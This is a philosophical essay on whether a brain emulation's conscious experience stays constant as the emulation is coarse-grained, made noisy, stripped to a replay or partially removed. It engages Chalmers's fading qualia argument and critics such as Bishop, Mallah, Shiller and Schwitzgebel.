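Chalmers thinks that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in her experience. He warns that if we deny this, everyone's colour experience might be changing all the time without their noticing, since the molecules in a living brain shift constantly without affecting what its neurons do, and these shifts could be altering experience. This is a good reason to expect experience to stay constant when a degradation is smaller than the brain's ordinary noise, because a brain already goes through changes of that size from moment to moment, but the argument doesn't cover larger degradations.

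Switching abruptly between a fine network and a coarse one could disturb the rest of Mira's brain. Chalmers's two circuits are exact functional twins, so they stay in corresponding states, but a fine and a coarse network with identical inputs may soon spike at different times, even if their statistics agree, as happened in the cortex simulations with rounded weights. The engineers could copy the state across at each switch, but when switching from coarse to fine, they would have to invent the detail that the coarse version had discarded. Mira might therefore notice the switching even if neither version alone would lead her to say anything odd. So the switching test is stricter than testing the two emulations separately, and could reveal a difference earlier in the series.

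Chalmers admits that someone might fail to notice a change at the edge of her visual field, where she isn't attending. But he finds the idea that experience depends on organization only where she is attending unattractive, since an inverted colour would presumably have to flip back as soon as she looked at it. This would be less strange in an emulation, where a program might save computation by simulating part of Mira's visual field finely only when she attends to it. Her attention would then change the processing.

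Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They imagine a man, Bob, whose brain can be connected either to his own visual cortex (CarboBob) or to a silicon copy (SiliBob). After the switch, SiliBob sees a blue apple where CarboBob saw a red one. To notice this, SiliBob would have to compare his blue with CarboBob's red, and van Heuveln and colleagues doubt that a brain stores past colours in a way that allows this. They propose that people remember a colour by rebuilding the experience with some of the machinery that first produced it. SiliBob rebuilds his memory with the silicon cortex, so he also remembers the apple as blue, and as far as he can tell it never changed.

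They support this with a more drastic case, in which each flip of the switch destroys the old brain and creates a new one. SiliBob is then physically the same as he would have been if CarboBob had never existed, so it would be odd if he could tell that someone before him had seen red. Similarly, when the coarse region is connected, Mira might remember the apple as always having looked washed out.

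The engineers could avoid relying on memory by running the left half of Mira's visual field coarsely and the right half finely, then showing her a red wall that fills both. If coarse processing produces a paler red, she sees both reds at once and still judges the wall to be one even colour. This avoids the equivocation, since there is only one subject at one time. But it puts Mira in Joe's predicament for half of her visual field, so it is only as convincing as the claim that nobody could be mistaken in the way Joe is. Mogensen points out that Chalmers now ranks the fading argument above the dancing one.

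### Small differences that add up

Neither version of the argument rules out differences too small to notice. Chalmers concedes that there may be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, each indistinguishable from its neighbours. He considers this a minor problem because his switch replaces at least a tenth of the brain at a time, which leaves too few steps to get from red to blue unnoticed.

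A degradation series can have any number of steps. Suppose each step makes Mira's reds less vivid by a hundredth of the smallest difference she could notice. After 5,000 steps, her reds have faded by fifty noticeable differences. If the engineers only switch between an emulation and its immediate neighbour, they will never find a difference, and they may conclude that nothing has happened.

They can avoid this by comparing every emulation directly with the reference emulation, which is already how the breaking point is defined. If a noticeable difference in experience always shows up in what the subject is disposed to judge, then nothing before the breaking point can have faded by more than about one noticeable difference. This would show constancy within a margin, but not strict constancy. The margin could also hide more than a single shade, because Mira might have lost slightly too little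 to notice in each of colour, pitch, touch and smell. If the tests are short or crude, the margin is wider than it looks.

### Which behaviour?

Behaviour could mean what Mira actually does, in which case an emulation can be made much coarser or noisier before her behaviour changes. The simulated cell with 20 ms time steps fired at nearly the right rate for a strong input, although it would have responded wrongly to weaker ones. An emulation made of such cells might get through a quiet afternoon without an odd remark, yet be unable to handle a question that nobody asked.

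If behaviour means dispositions, it includes how the emulation would answer questions nobody has asked, so it changes earlier as the emulation is simplified. On a strict reading, it changes almost immediately, because nearly every inexact simplification alters some disposition a little. The engineers have to decide how large a difference matters, and in what circumstances.

Behaviour could also mean only what Mira would say about her experience, which may stay the same for longer than her other dispositions. She might confuse two similar greens, or do worse on a memory test, and still say that colours look as vivid as ever. People describe their experience in fairly general words, which fit many different experiences.

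The argument for constancy needs the subject's dispositions in general to stay the same, because its fourth premise is about a subject whose faculties are working, and only her dispositions can show whether they are. Correct outputs alone don't show that she was judging anything, since she might have said "bright red" whatever was going on in her colour processing. If only her descriptions of her experience match, and she can no longer tell the colours apart, she is closer to Chalmers's dog, whose poorer colour experience nobody finds paradoxical.

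### Same behaviour, different insides

Even a system with all the right dispositions might lack Mira's experience. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking them up. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length in advance. When someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line from it. It talks well but never works anything out. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) give a giant look-up table as an example of a system structured so unlike a human or an animal that a theorist might decline to call it conscious.

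Engineers could in principle get from Mira to a machine of this kind without ever changing her behaviour. One emulated neuron might have 256 possible voltages and 256 possible levels of total input. A table with 65,536 rows can list its next voltage, and whether it fires, for every combination. Replacing the neuron's equation with this table seems harmless. Next, the engineers merge the tables of two neighbouring neurons into one table of about 4.3 billion rows, one for every combination of both voltages and both inputs. They keep merging until the whole brain is one table. This is coarse-graining in the sense that the number of parts falls, although the number of states per part grows exponentially.

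Mira's behaviour stays the same throughout the series. If experience stays constant until behaviour changes, the final table therefore has all of her experience, although it no longer has separate parts that affect one another as her neurons did. Chalmers's clerk, who runs a brain from marks on paper, at least keeps a record for each neuron and updates the records from one another. Anyone who thinks the table feels nothing has to say that experience was lost somewhere along the series without a change in behaviour. They then face Chalmers's dilemma, in which either experience disappeared suddenly or there was a subject like Joe along the way.

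Nobody could build this table. It would need about 1.5 × 10^48 rows for ten merged neurons, and more rows than there are atoms in the Earth for eleven. Chalmers's principle is about what the laws of nature permit, so a defender can say that it doesn't have to cover a machine that could never exist.

The table shows that his standard for a fine enough grain needs tightening. The standard requires only that a description determine all of Mira's behavioural dispositions, and describing her as a single component with a vast number of states does that. The table fits this description as well as her emulated brain does. A principle that experience stays constant therefore has to require some correspondence between the parts, as well as between the wholes.

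Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, build a general argument on the fact that other systems can match a brain's outputs using far less material. In their account, an experimenter tests a theory of consciousness by inferring a subject's experience from reports or other behaviour and comparing it with the experiences the theory predicts from internal data, such as a brain scan. If the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, the experiment falsifies the theory. A substitution swaps the subject for a system that gives the same reports but is so different inside that the theory's predictions for the two have nothing in common. The experimenter infers the same experience for both, because the inference uses only the reports. So either the inference is wrong or the theory is wrong about at least one of the two systems.

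Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data can vary while the reports stay fixed, there is a substitution for every possible report, so either every inference from reports is mistaken or the theory is already false. The proof assumes only that the theory doesn't make the same prediction about everything. In an artificial neural network, for example, a programmer can add hidden units and change their connections without changing the output. A network without loops can even produce the same outputs as one with loops. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by Φ, which is zero for a network without loops, so it would assign different levels of consciousness to two systems with the same outputs.

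A theory could avoid the problem by making experience depend strictly on reports. Its predictions would then never conflict with an experimenter's inferences, so no experiment could count against it. The view that experience stays constant until reports change is untestable in the same way if reports are the only evidence used. Mira's unchanged answers would seem to confirm it whatever the engineers changed inside her.

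A defender of constancy can answer the theorem by trusting reports only from systems built much like the reference emulation. These would include Mira after a few small steps, but not the look-up table. The theorem needs a wide range of possible substitutes, and among such similar systems there may be none different enough for it to apply. But the defender then needs to know which internal similarities matter, and can't learn that from the reports alone.

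### Whether to believe Mira

Udell and Schwitzgebel examine a test that the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed for people who wonder whether silicon can support experience. The person has her brain replaced with chips one region at a time, and introspects at each stage to check whether she has lost any experience. They object that anyone who needs this test already distrusts what a fully replaced person would say about her experience. If so, there is no obvious reason to trust the same words from someone who is nine-tenths or half replaced. They call this an audience problem.

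In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) makes the same complaint about Joe. Chalmers wants to persuade readers who are undecided about whether Robot, the all-silicon duplicate, has experiences. They could start with their trust in an ordinary human and extend it towards Robot, or start with their doubts about Robot and extend those towards the human. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the story that favours one direction. He has given a different argument for a conclusion like Chalmers's, and isn't defending the view that silicon feels nothing.

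A mistake like Joe's would also be easy to explain. In a toy example from Udell and Schwitzgebel, the brain contains an introspection module that checks what is being felt by sending signals to other regions. A chip replaces the region that normally produces feelings of thirst and returns the same signal the living tissue would have, so the module reports thirst whether or not the chip supports any feeling. Nobody thinks introspection is this simple, but a more complicated process that relied on signals from the replaced parts could go wrong in the same way. Schwitzgebel compares it to looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light green, where even someone with excellent eyesight would see a green tree.

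Mira's case differs from Joe's because her series has no Robot. Both sides accept the reference emulation, and the system at the far end can barely do anything, so it makes no fluent claims for anyone to distrust. Doubt therefore can't spread back from the end of the series as Schwitzgebel describes.

It can still arise in the middle. Someone who thinks visual experience depends on interaction among cortical neurons will suspect that a region like the shrunken visual cortex, which lost most of that interaction, could send the right signals to the rest of Mira's brain after the experience had faded. Her introspection would rely on those signals, so she would conclude that her visual experience was intact.

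A defender can reply that scientists presumably came to believe the interaction matters by comparing brain activity with what people said they saw, so the opponent relies on reports too. The opponent can answer that it is reasonable to trust reports from normal brains while doubting those from altered ones. Neither argument is decisive, but the defender can no longer treat Mira's report as settling the matter.

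Mogensen reports that Block, in his 2023 book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, rejects the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. Block says Joe has a pathology, because the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely. In Block's view, Chalmers assumes the point in dispute when he defines health in functional terms. Mogensen thinks this is a fair objection, though he finds something bizarre about Joe and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

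It is a bigger threat to Mira's case, because her functioning has changed and Block can say so without disputing definitions. The best reply is that a loss of function isn't always a loss of judgement. Healthy brains are noisy, and we can still trust someone who has slept slightly less than usual to say whether her head hurts. So the defender can ask for some sign that Mira forms beliefs badly. A useful test would be to have her bet on whether she can tell two shades apart, and then check. If her confidence still matches her performance, she knows her own abilities, and any error must be confined to her judgements about how things feel. Such a limited error seems less likely than a general breakdown, but the test can't exclude it.

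On some theories, even a healthy person could have an experience that introspection misses. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity looping within regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Mogensen points out that such activity need not be available for report. Coarse-graining those regions might then reduce Mira's experience without changing what she says. On a global theory, where experience involves sharing information widely across the brain, a hidden loss is less likely, because the systems that form judgements would be among those receiving the information. These theories remain in dispute.

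### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest close to the reference emulation. There the coarse-graining is exact or nearly so, the added errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, and each part still does almost what it did before. Anyone who thinks that experience fades under changes this small would have to worry about it fading in ordinary people too. Udell and Schwitzgebel concede that their objection might lose some force if any loss of experience were sure to begin early, when the subject was still much like the original. But they see no reason to expect that in the silicon series.

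With further degradation, Mira's rhythms may weaken and outside input may come to drive her neurons more than they drive each other, even before she reaches the breaking point. Her unchanged reports are then good evidence of unchanged experience only if experience depends on what reaches judgement, and on local theories it does not. The engineers could not tell from her behaviour when these changes had begun. They would have to examine the activity inside the emulation, and they would need a theory of consciousness to know what to look for.

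## Would the same reasoning make a recording conscious?

Mira's reports might stay the same while the activity inside her emulated brain changes. Engineers could instead keep everything that happens inside her over some period the same, but remove her ability to have done anything else. The result would be close to a recording. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) argued that the gradual-replacement argument applies just as well to this change as to replacing neurons with silicon chips. If it does, the recording has the same experience as the original. Bishop takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

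### Deleting what a run never uses

Bishop starts from a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel has three positions and clicks on to the next one every second, unless someone applies a brake. A lamp lights up at one of the positions. This table gives all the rules for the wheel:

| Current position | Next position, brake off | Next position, brake on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
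| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the brake stays off, a wheel that starts at position 1 repeats the sequence 1, 2, 3, and the right-hand column is never used. A clockwork toy without a brake could do the same. Once the inputs are fixed, the branching rules allow only one path.

Bishop then imagines two robots. R1 runs a program with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious creature, so Chalmers would say that it has experience. R1 looks at a red square for a fixed period and repeatedly reports the colour. R2 goes through the same computational states during that period but can't do anything else. Engineers turn R1 into R2 by deleting, one at a time, the program branches that this run never takes.

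R1 sees bright red. If R2 doesn't, then some robot in the series is the first that doesn't. The only difference between it and the robot before it is a piece of program that this run never uses. Bishop finds it implausible that this could change what a robot experiences. He concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience, and that counterfactual sensitivity is therefore irrelevant.

He combines this with Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that any physical object open to its surroundings passes through a series of states that never repeats, and that an observer can label those states in any way. For example, as a car's milometer counts from 1 to 6, an observer can label 1 and 4 "position 1", 2 and 5 "position 2", and 3 and 6 "position 3". The milometer then goes through the same sequence as the wheel. An observer could label the states of a rock in the same way. So if a sequence of states is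 enough for seeing red, rocks see red too, and functionalism is "crediting too many things with the phenomenal quality of mind".

The deletions alone don't show that a rock would also see red, though. Without its unused branches, R1 still has a program that takes it from each state to the next. Bishop also has to assume that labelling an object's states in the right order is enough to make it run the program. Someone could accept that the stripped robot sees red and still reject this assumption.

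### The recording as an extreme coarse-graining

Engineers could do this to Mira using the neuron tables from the look-up machine. Suppose each of her emulated neurons works from its own table of 65,536 rows. She looks at a red square for ten seconds. Each neuron consults its table once every millisecond, or 10,000 times in total, so at least 55,536 of its rows go unused. The engineers record which rows these are, reset Mira to her starting state, delete the unused rows and run her again with the same input. If the emulation makes random errors, they have to reproduce those too. In this second run, which I'll call stripped Mira, every neuron fires exactly when it did before.

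The engineers can then replace each neuron's remaining rows with a list of its 10,000 voltages and spikes, in the order they occurred. The neuron reads down the list regardless of its input. Once every neuron works this way, no neuron affects any other, and Mira has become a replay.

An exact coarse-graining requires c(F(x)) = G(c(x)) for every state x, but stripped Mira requires it only for the states x₀, x₁, ..., x_T that she actually passes through. For any other state, G can give the wrong answer or none at all. Rounding and longer time steps usually introduce small errors in many places, while stripping introduces no errors on the actual path but leaves Mira unable to function as soon as she departs from it. The simulated cell with 20 ms time steps was a mild version of this.

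If experience stays constant for as long as Mira's actual behaviour does, the replay has all of her experience, because it says "red" whenever she did. If experience depends instead on her dispositions, meaning what she would do in other circumstances, the argument for constancy stops applying once the deletions have removed enough of them.

### Does a replay believe anything?

Chalmers answered Bishop on a web page of replies to his critics, which he stopped updating around 2005 but says he mostly stands by. He isn't sure how the deletions would work in a system with many interacting parts, but he grants that something like them is possible. They would gradually turn a counterfactually sensitive system into a "wind-up" system that can carry out only one run, and Chalmers thinks this process plausibly destroys the system's beliefs. The fading argument depends on a subject who keeps her beliefs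 but is wrong about her experience, so it doesn't apply here.

Halfway through the deletions, Mira still says that the square is red. But if someone had swapped it for a green one, she might have said "red" anyway, or nothing, and she couldn't have named a fruit of the same colour if asked. Someone who really believed the square was red would get most of these things right. The less Mira could have done with her supposed belief, the less reason there is to think she has it. By this point, her faculties no longer work as the argument for constancy requires.

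Bishop had tried to answer this objection in advance. He imagines that R1's camera is disconnected from its frame store, the memory that holds the current image, and that the frame store now always contains a red square. R1 can no longer respond to what is in front of it. But its program hasn't changed and reads the same numbers from memory as before, so Bishop thinks its experience must be the same too, rather like that of a person hallucinating red. He concludes that losing sensitivity to input doesn't affect experience.

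Chalmers replies that experience depends on whether the processes inside the system are counterfactually sensitive, as a blind person's still are. He compares an ordinary human, a blind human and a humanoid programmed to go through one particular series of brain states, and finds it most plausible that only the humanoid lacks experience. He is right that the frame store case shows less than Bishop needs, because R1 with a broken camera, unlike R2, could still answer a new question or change its mind. But his verdict on the humanoid is an intuition that Bishop's argument is meant to make us doubt.

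In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah finds the reply reasonable but incomplete. Engineers could put the replay parts only in Mira's visual system and leave the regions that form her beliefs unchanged. Those regions would receive the same signals as before and could still respond if the signals were different. If her visual experience fades, she is wrong about it even though her capacity for belief is intact.

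Chalmers could say that her belief about the square depends partly on her visual system, so damage there also impairs the belief. But he accepts that a system with constant input can be conscious. Suppose the engineers start with a recording just behind Mira's eyes and move its inner edge deeper into her visual system, one stage of processing at a time. At first she is like R1 with its broken camera. Later, most of her visual system is a recording, yet she can still think, remember and talk about what she takes herself to see. If the red fades somewhere in between, her case is a lot like Joe's.

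Mallah also argues that Chalmers's opponents can use the same reply he does. Chalmers admits that beliefs can disappear while behaviour during a run stays the same, and that experience can then disappear with them. An opponent of functionalism can say that silicon chips gradually destroy a person's beliefs in the same way while she goes on talking. Mallah thinks the fading argument therefore has no force against a committed dualist, who already thinks that a functional duplicate without experience would have no beliefs either.

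The two cases aren't quite parallel, though. We can doubt the half-stripped robot's beliefs without considering experience at all, because it would fail if anyone asked it something new. Joe would pass every such test, so an opponent who denies that he has beliefs has to claim that belief itself depends on what a brain is made of. That is a larger claim than saying that experience depends on it, and Searle's case of the trapped patient, who believes he is going blind as the chips take over, doesn't require it.

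The rejoinder is stronger against the argument about Mira, because her dispositions do deteriorate. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's reply to Bishop accepts that lost capacities can damage belief before anything goes visibly wrong. An opponent of constancy can then ask how much of Mira's belief is gone by the hundredth step. Mallah thinks that experience does diminish in Bishop's series, just as it would if the engineers simply removed the parts.

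### Can an unused capacity make a difference?

It still seems odd that deleting something that was never going to be used could affect what an experience is like. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes a version of this puzzle from Klein. Whether a system is computing something depends on what it would have done with other inputs, but experience presumably depends only on what does happen. The usual reply is that computers are useful because they would also have handled other inputs correctly. That is a good reason to include this reliability in the definition of computation, but it doesn't explain why Mira's experience should depend on it.

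Chalmers answers that it is hard to see how any physical property could give rise to experience. He thinks a contingent law of nature connects the two, so he sees no special difficulty in a law that involves dispositions. This answer works for a dualist like him, but someone who thinks that experience just is a physical process can't appeal to an unexplained law and has to say how an unused branch belongs to that process.

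Chrisley (2006), in his talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, defends that kind of view. He reads Bishop as arguing that if experience depends on counterfactuals, two physically identical states could differ in experience. Chrisley replies that systems that would behave differently must also differ in some actual property. In stripped Mira, for instance, the memory that held the deleted rows now holds something else. He also thinks the argument proves too much, since ordinary causal explanations routinely appeal to counterfactuals. If counterfactuals couldn't explain anything, computational states couldn't even explain what a computer does.

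This shows that a physicalist can let unused capacities matter, though not that they do, since the deleted rows were physically present but influenced nothing during the ten seconds. Chrisley's more interesting suggestion is that some capacities are part of the experience itself. On the theory he draws on, perceiving something involves expecting how it would look if one moved, and this expectation is a disposition to produce a certain state if one did move. A tomato then looks round partly because the viewer is ready to see its far side. If this is right, deleting the rows for what Mira's brain would have done had she leaned left could change how the tomato looks to her even if she sits still.

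Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify which unused capacities matter for consciousness. They require a computation to hold up across a range of inputs and disturbances, which rules out replays and Putnam's rock, whose "states" are only labels chosen by an observer. But they don't want to count every capacity that could have been useful. In 1989 Tim Maudlin imagined a machine called Olympia that carries out a single run by a very simple mechanism. Backup machinery can be attached that would take over if the input were different, but it does nothing during the actual run. It is hard to believe that adding idle machinery could produce an experience.

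Kanai and Ma therefore count a capacity only if the component responsible for it is also helping to produce the system's current state. In their example, this component is a memory register that the system reads and writes at every step, so changing its contents would change what happens next. Olympia's backup fails this test because it is not helping to produce the current state.

How this applies to Mira depends on how her neurons work. If each one uses an equation, the same arithmetic produces both the responses it makes and those it would have made to other inputs, so its capacity for those other responses counts. If each one uses a table, an unused row is as idle as Olympia's backup, and deleting it shouldn't matter. But someone could treat the whole table as one component that is in use at every step, and then deleting any row damages a component in use. Whether the deletion matters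 therefore depends on how finely we divide the neuron into parts.

### The bomb that never goes off

Derek Shiller devised a case in which nothing is deleted. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, a response to his article, quotes it in full. An ordinary person stands next to a very sensitive bomb that has a high chance of exploding each millisecond. Tiny vibrations in the air determine whether it explodes, so its failure to explode doesn't depend on anything the person does or would have done. By luck, it never explodes.

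The bystander is surely conscious, but a functionalist who thinks experience depends on how a brain would probably develop from each state has trouble explaining why. Suppose the bomb has a one in two chance of exploding every millisecond. Her chance of surviving one second is then about one in 10^301. From nearly every state her brain is in, the most likely next step is its destruction. The bomb therefore changes how her brain would probably develop, but not what actually happens in it.

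Shiller considers several ways functionalists could respond and finds problems with each. They could ignore external forces, but brains depend on some of them, such as pressure. They could ignore only abnormal forces, but if "normal" means whatever is usual for a population or its ancestors, then whether someone is conscious depends on people who lived far away or long ago. They could ignore only destructive forces, but the bomb could be a magnetic device that will probably scramble the bystander's visual cortex without destroying it.

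Another option is to hold fixed the forces that actually act on her. Let P(y | x) be the normal probability that her brain goes from state x to state y in the next millisecond, and let b be the chance of an explosion. With the bomb nearby, the probability of that transition falls to (1 − b)P(y | x). But given that the bomb doesn't go off, it is

(1 − b)P(y | x) / (1 − b) = P(y | x)

which is what it was without the bomb. This gives the right answer for the bystander, but functionalists then need to say what else to hold fixed. If they hold fixed everything that actually happened, including the red square, the replay comes out the same as Mira. Shiller's objection is that some systems rely on changing external forces in order to work at all. If the theory holds those forces fixed, it denies such systems experience even when they are otherwise functionally like a conscious one.

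Functionalists could also say that the bomb doesn't change the bystander's dispositions and would only stop her from exercising them. Shiller doubts that there is always a fact about whether something has changed a person's dispositions or only blocked them. He also describes a version in which the bombs are inside her synapses, so functionalists can no longer answer by distinguishing her brain from its surroundings.

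According to the response to Shiller, functionalists could drop dispositions and say that experience depends on which states actually cause which others. Philosophers originally introduced counterfactuals to avoid the conclusion that a wall runs every program, but a wall and a laptop running Microsoft Word also differ in the causes and effects that actually occur in them. The response also points out that people stay conscious while driving, playing sport or fighting in a war, when their surroundings could easily have disrupted their brains but didn't. This evidence applies well to the bomb on the pavement but less well to the bombs in the synapses, because nobody has lived through anything like them.

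It also suggests, without working out the details, that fading and dancing qualia arguments support the intuition that the bystander is conscious. One version would start with a bomb that has almost no chance of exploding and make it slightly more sensitive at each step. If the bystander's experience faded, she would be wrong about it even though nothing in her brain had changed. Chalmers's reply to Bishop doesn't help here, because it is hard to believe that a person gradually loses her beliefs because someone has adjusted a bomb near her.

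The appeal to actual causes also separates the two versions of Mira. In stripped Mira, signals from one neuron still make another fire, as they did in the original run. She has lost only responses that she never made, so on this view her experience is intact. In the replay, the neurons fire at the same times, but each one follows its own list and none makes another fire, so her experience could be lost.

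This response needs an account of what it is for one event to cause another that doesn't bring the dispositions back in. It can allow that causal relations support some counterfactuals. A neuron in stripped Mira probably wouldn't have fired if its neighbours had been silent, because it would have found no row with an instruction to fire. The neuron needs that sensitivity for its neighbours to have caused it to fire, but it doesn't need to have been ready to respond to a green square.

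### Damage that nothing calls on

A defender of constancy has to decide whether Mira's experience depends on capacities she doesn't use. If it does, she could lose some of her experience during ten seconds in which every neuron does what it would have done otherwise, and the defender must explain to Shiller why the bystander doesn't affect experience. If it doesn't, she can lose the dispositions that mark the breaking point while her experience continues.

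The second answer seems better to me, provided that her neurons still affect one another as before. It fits how people think about ordinary losses. If the engineers deleted Mira's French on an afternoon when nobody spoke French to her, few people would worry that the basketball players' shirts had looked less red. Chrisley's expectations are harder to handle, because losing the readiness to see a tomato's far side might affect how its near side looks. Someone who defends the second answer and accepts his account of perception has to treat that readiness as part of what is happening.

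This answer makes dispositions less important than the argument from accurate judgement seemed to make them. They are evidence that Mira is judging her experience and not just producing words. Damaging them makes her reports less trustworthy, but that doesn't by itself mean her experience has changed. The engineers have better evidence about stripped Mira, because they can compare her run with the original one, which both sides accept as conscious, and check that every signal had the same effect.

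They can rarely do this in an ordinary degradation series. Rounding and longer time steps change what the neurons actually do, often within a few milliseconds. Noise is closer to the bomb, because a component with a 1% error rate may make no errors for a while. A defender can then say that the character of Mira's experience is unaffected, although Bostrom's unreliable computer raises the question of how much experience such a lucky run produces. But at that rate almost every long run contains errors, and the defender then has to argue that Mira's experience survives them.

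## Could experience lose detail as the emulation loses detail?

Once the errors in Mira's emulation are large enough to change what she can do, her experience can fade without making her wrong about it. Joe seemed impossible because his experience had faded while his abilities stayed the same. In drowsiness and in a dog's limited colour vision, by contrast, abilities are weaker too. Chalmers likewise thinks experience fades along with function as we go back through our ancestors to trilobites.

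Past the breaking point, Mira is more like the dog than like Joe. She can tell fewer shades apart and reports fewer. If she also experiences fewer, her reports are accurate and Chalmers's objection does not apply.

### From 64 greys to 4

Suppose 63 emulated cells register the brightness of one patch in Mira's visual field. Each cell is either on or off and has its own threshold, so black turns on none of them and white turns on all of them. The rest of her brain uses only the number of cells that are on, which can be anything from 0 to 63, so she can distinguish 64 greys.

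The engineers now add noise. Each time Mira looks, each cell has a probability e of being in the wrong state. If k cells should be on, the average number that are on is

63e + (1 − 2e)k

and the variance is 63e(1 − e). Let's say that Mira can distinguish two greys if, seeing one after the other, she picks the lighter one about five times out of six. At an error rate of 10%, she gets neighbouring greys right only 59% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. She reaches five out of six for greys that are four levels apart, so about 16 distinguishable greys remain. At an error rate of 34%, the greys have to be 16 levels apart, and about 4 remain.

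| Error rate per cell | Distinguishable greys | The same number in bits | Pairs among those greys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 6 | 2,016 |
| 10% | 16 | 4 | 120 |
| 34% | 4 | 2 | 6 |

These cells are invented, but they show why the number of bits per simulated variable isn't the same as the number of bits of perceived detail. Every cell in the table has one bit, at every error rate. Together, 63 one-bit cells give Mira six bits of brightness, much as a newspaper photograph gets its greys from dots of black ink. Mira might therefore lose no detail if engineers rounded each cell's output from a 64-bit number to a single bit, as long as the thresholds stayed spread out. But if a third of the cells had the wrong output, storing their voltages with 64 bits wouldn't bring back the lost greys.

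Removing cells causes a different kind of loss. With 15 reliable cells Mira has 16 greys, and with 3 she has 4, the same numbers as before. With 3 cells, though, a smoothly shaded ball would have four flat bands with sharp boundaries. She could always distinguish two greys on either side of a boundary, but never two within a band. With 63 noisy cells there would be no bands, and she would instead keep confusing neighbouring shades. If her experience follows her abilities, the ball probably looks different to her with 3 reliable cells than with 63 noisy ones, even though a test that only counted greys would give the same score in both cases.

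This removes a reason for thinking that she couldn't experience fewer greys, but it doesn't prove that she does. Suppose the 63 cells work perfectly and the noise is in the connection that carries their total to the regions where Mira forms judgements. She would confuse the same greys as before. If Lamme is right that activity within the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, she might still see 64 greys but be unable to use them. If experience requires sharing information across the brain, she presumably sees 4. The engineers can't settle this by giving her more cards to sort, because she would sort them the same way in either case.

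Heavy noise could also damage the regions that form her judgements. She might then go on praising the subtle shading of a photograph out of habit, after she had lost the ability to see it. This would be less strange than Joe's case, because her faculties really would be damaged. But her reports would no longer be a good guide to how much detail was left in her experience.

### Fewer contents, duller contents, or less consciousness

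People use "fading" for several changes. Mira's experience might contain less, because she sees 4 greys instead of 64 or has lost her sense of smell. What she experiences might be duller, so that the basketball uniforms look washed out and the crowd sounds quiet. Or she might be conscious to a lesser degree, whatever she is conscious of.

The detail and intensity of an experience can change independently. A headache might lose its throb and its exact location behind the left eye but hurt just as much, or it might keep all its detail and hurt less.

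Joe has both of these losses. His reds have become a tepid pink, and many of the distinctions between them have gone. Chalmers presents this as a stage on the way to having no experience, but *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* questions whether pink illustrates this well. Schwitzgebel finds it natural to say that pink differs from red in what is experienced, and that seeing pink is no less an experience than seeing red. Someone looking at a pale pink wall has a complete experience of pale pink. Schwitzgebel doesn't press the point, because he thinks borderline consciousness is difficult or impossible to imagine, so any illustration is likely to mislead.

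The same goes for the distant rumble and the mild twinge. Each is a whole experience of something faint.

People often describe being conscious as having the lights on inside. In *The Light & the Room*, the philosopher Andrew Lee points out that consciousness could be the light, meaning whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, or the lit room, meaning what it feels like to be that creature. Washed-out uniforms and Mira's lost greys are both changes to the room, so we can't tell from them whether the light itself can be dimmer.

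### Mallah's partial brain

Mira could discover her losses by sorting cards, but Mallah describes a subject who loses experience and has no way to find out. Bishop's series turned a working mind into a recording by replacing its parts. Mallah thinks the replacement parts are a distraction, so he removes the original parts without replacing them.

At each step a little more of the brain goes, and a smaller piece is left. The remaining piece still has to receive the signals that the missing part would have sent, at the right moments. Mallah calls these signals boundary conditions, and he notes that they would normally be very improbable. Let a(t) be the state of the piece that remains, and let s(t) be the signals that reach it from outside. Then

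a(t+1) = f(a(t), s(t))

If the piece starts in its usual state and keeps getting its usual signals, it goes through exactly the same states as it would in a whole brain, even though the neurons that used to send those signals are gone.

Mallah thinks it implausible that consciousness would vanish suddenly as the remaining piece of brain gets smaller. It also can't stay unchanged, since the series ends with no brain at all. He concludes that less and less consciousness remains as the piece shrinks.

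Mallah's example is mental arithmetic. A person adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and is aware that she didn't need to carry the one. If the parts of her brain that dealt with the units are removed and their signals are supplied from outside, the partial brain thinks "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_" and still thinks that it didn't need to carry. It believes it added two-digit numbers but knows nothing about 3 plus 5. Mallah frames the example in terms of knowledge because consciousness is harder to reason about, and he doesn't claim that real brains divide up the digits this way.

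The blanks mark the missing units for the reader, but the partial brain doesn't experience a gap there, just as people don't see darkness behind their own heads. Mallah also allows that the remaining experience might get fuzzier instead of losing distinct parts. In either case, he says, the brain would lack the resources to detect the change.

Removing more of the brain makes it more mistaken about its own experience. If the visual system is gone but the regions that form higher-order beliefs are intact, the partial brain will falsely believe that it is seeing. Mallah takes this as evidence that there is no single place in the brain where a "mind's eye" inspects everything.

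### Can someone lose experience and be unable to notice?

Mallah is right that the partial brain couldn't notice. To notice, it would have to be in a state it wouldn't otherwise have been in, and the equation rules that out. Chalmers used similar reasoning against Searle's trapped patient.

The equation doesn't settle whether the partial brain has lost any experience. Mallah's argument works only if the missing neurons themselves contributed to the experience. Someone could say that they only delivered signals to the part of the brain that has the experience. On that view, removing the visual system while still supplying its signals doesn't change the experience, and the partial brain is right that it sees. Experience would disappear only when the engineers cut into the part that has it, and by then the brain's beliefs would be disappearing too. So Mallah's case of undetectable loss depends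 on experience being spread across the brain, which is one of the claims he wants the case to support.

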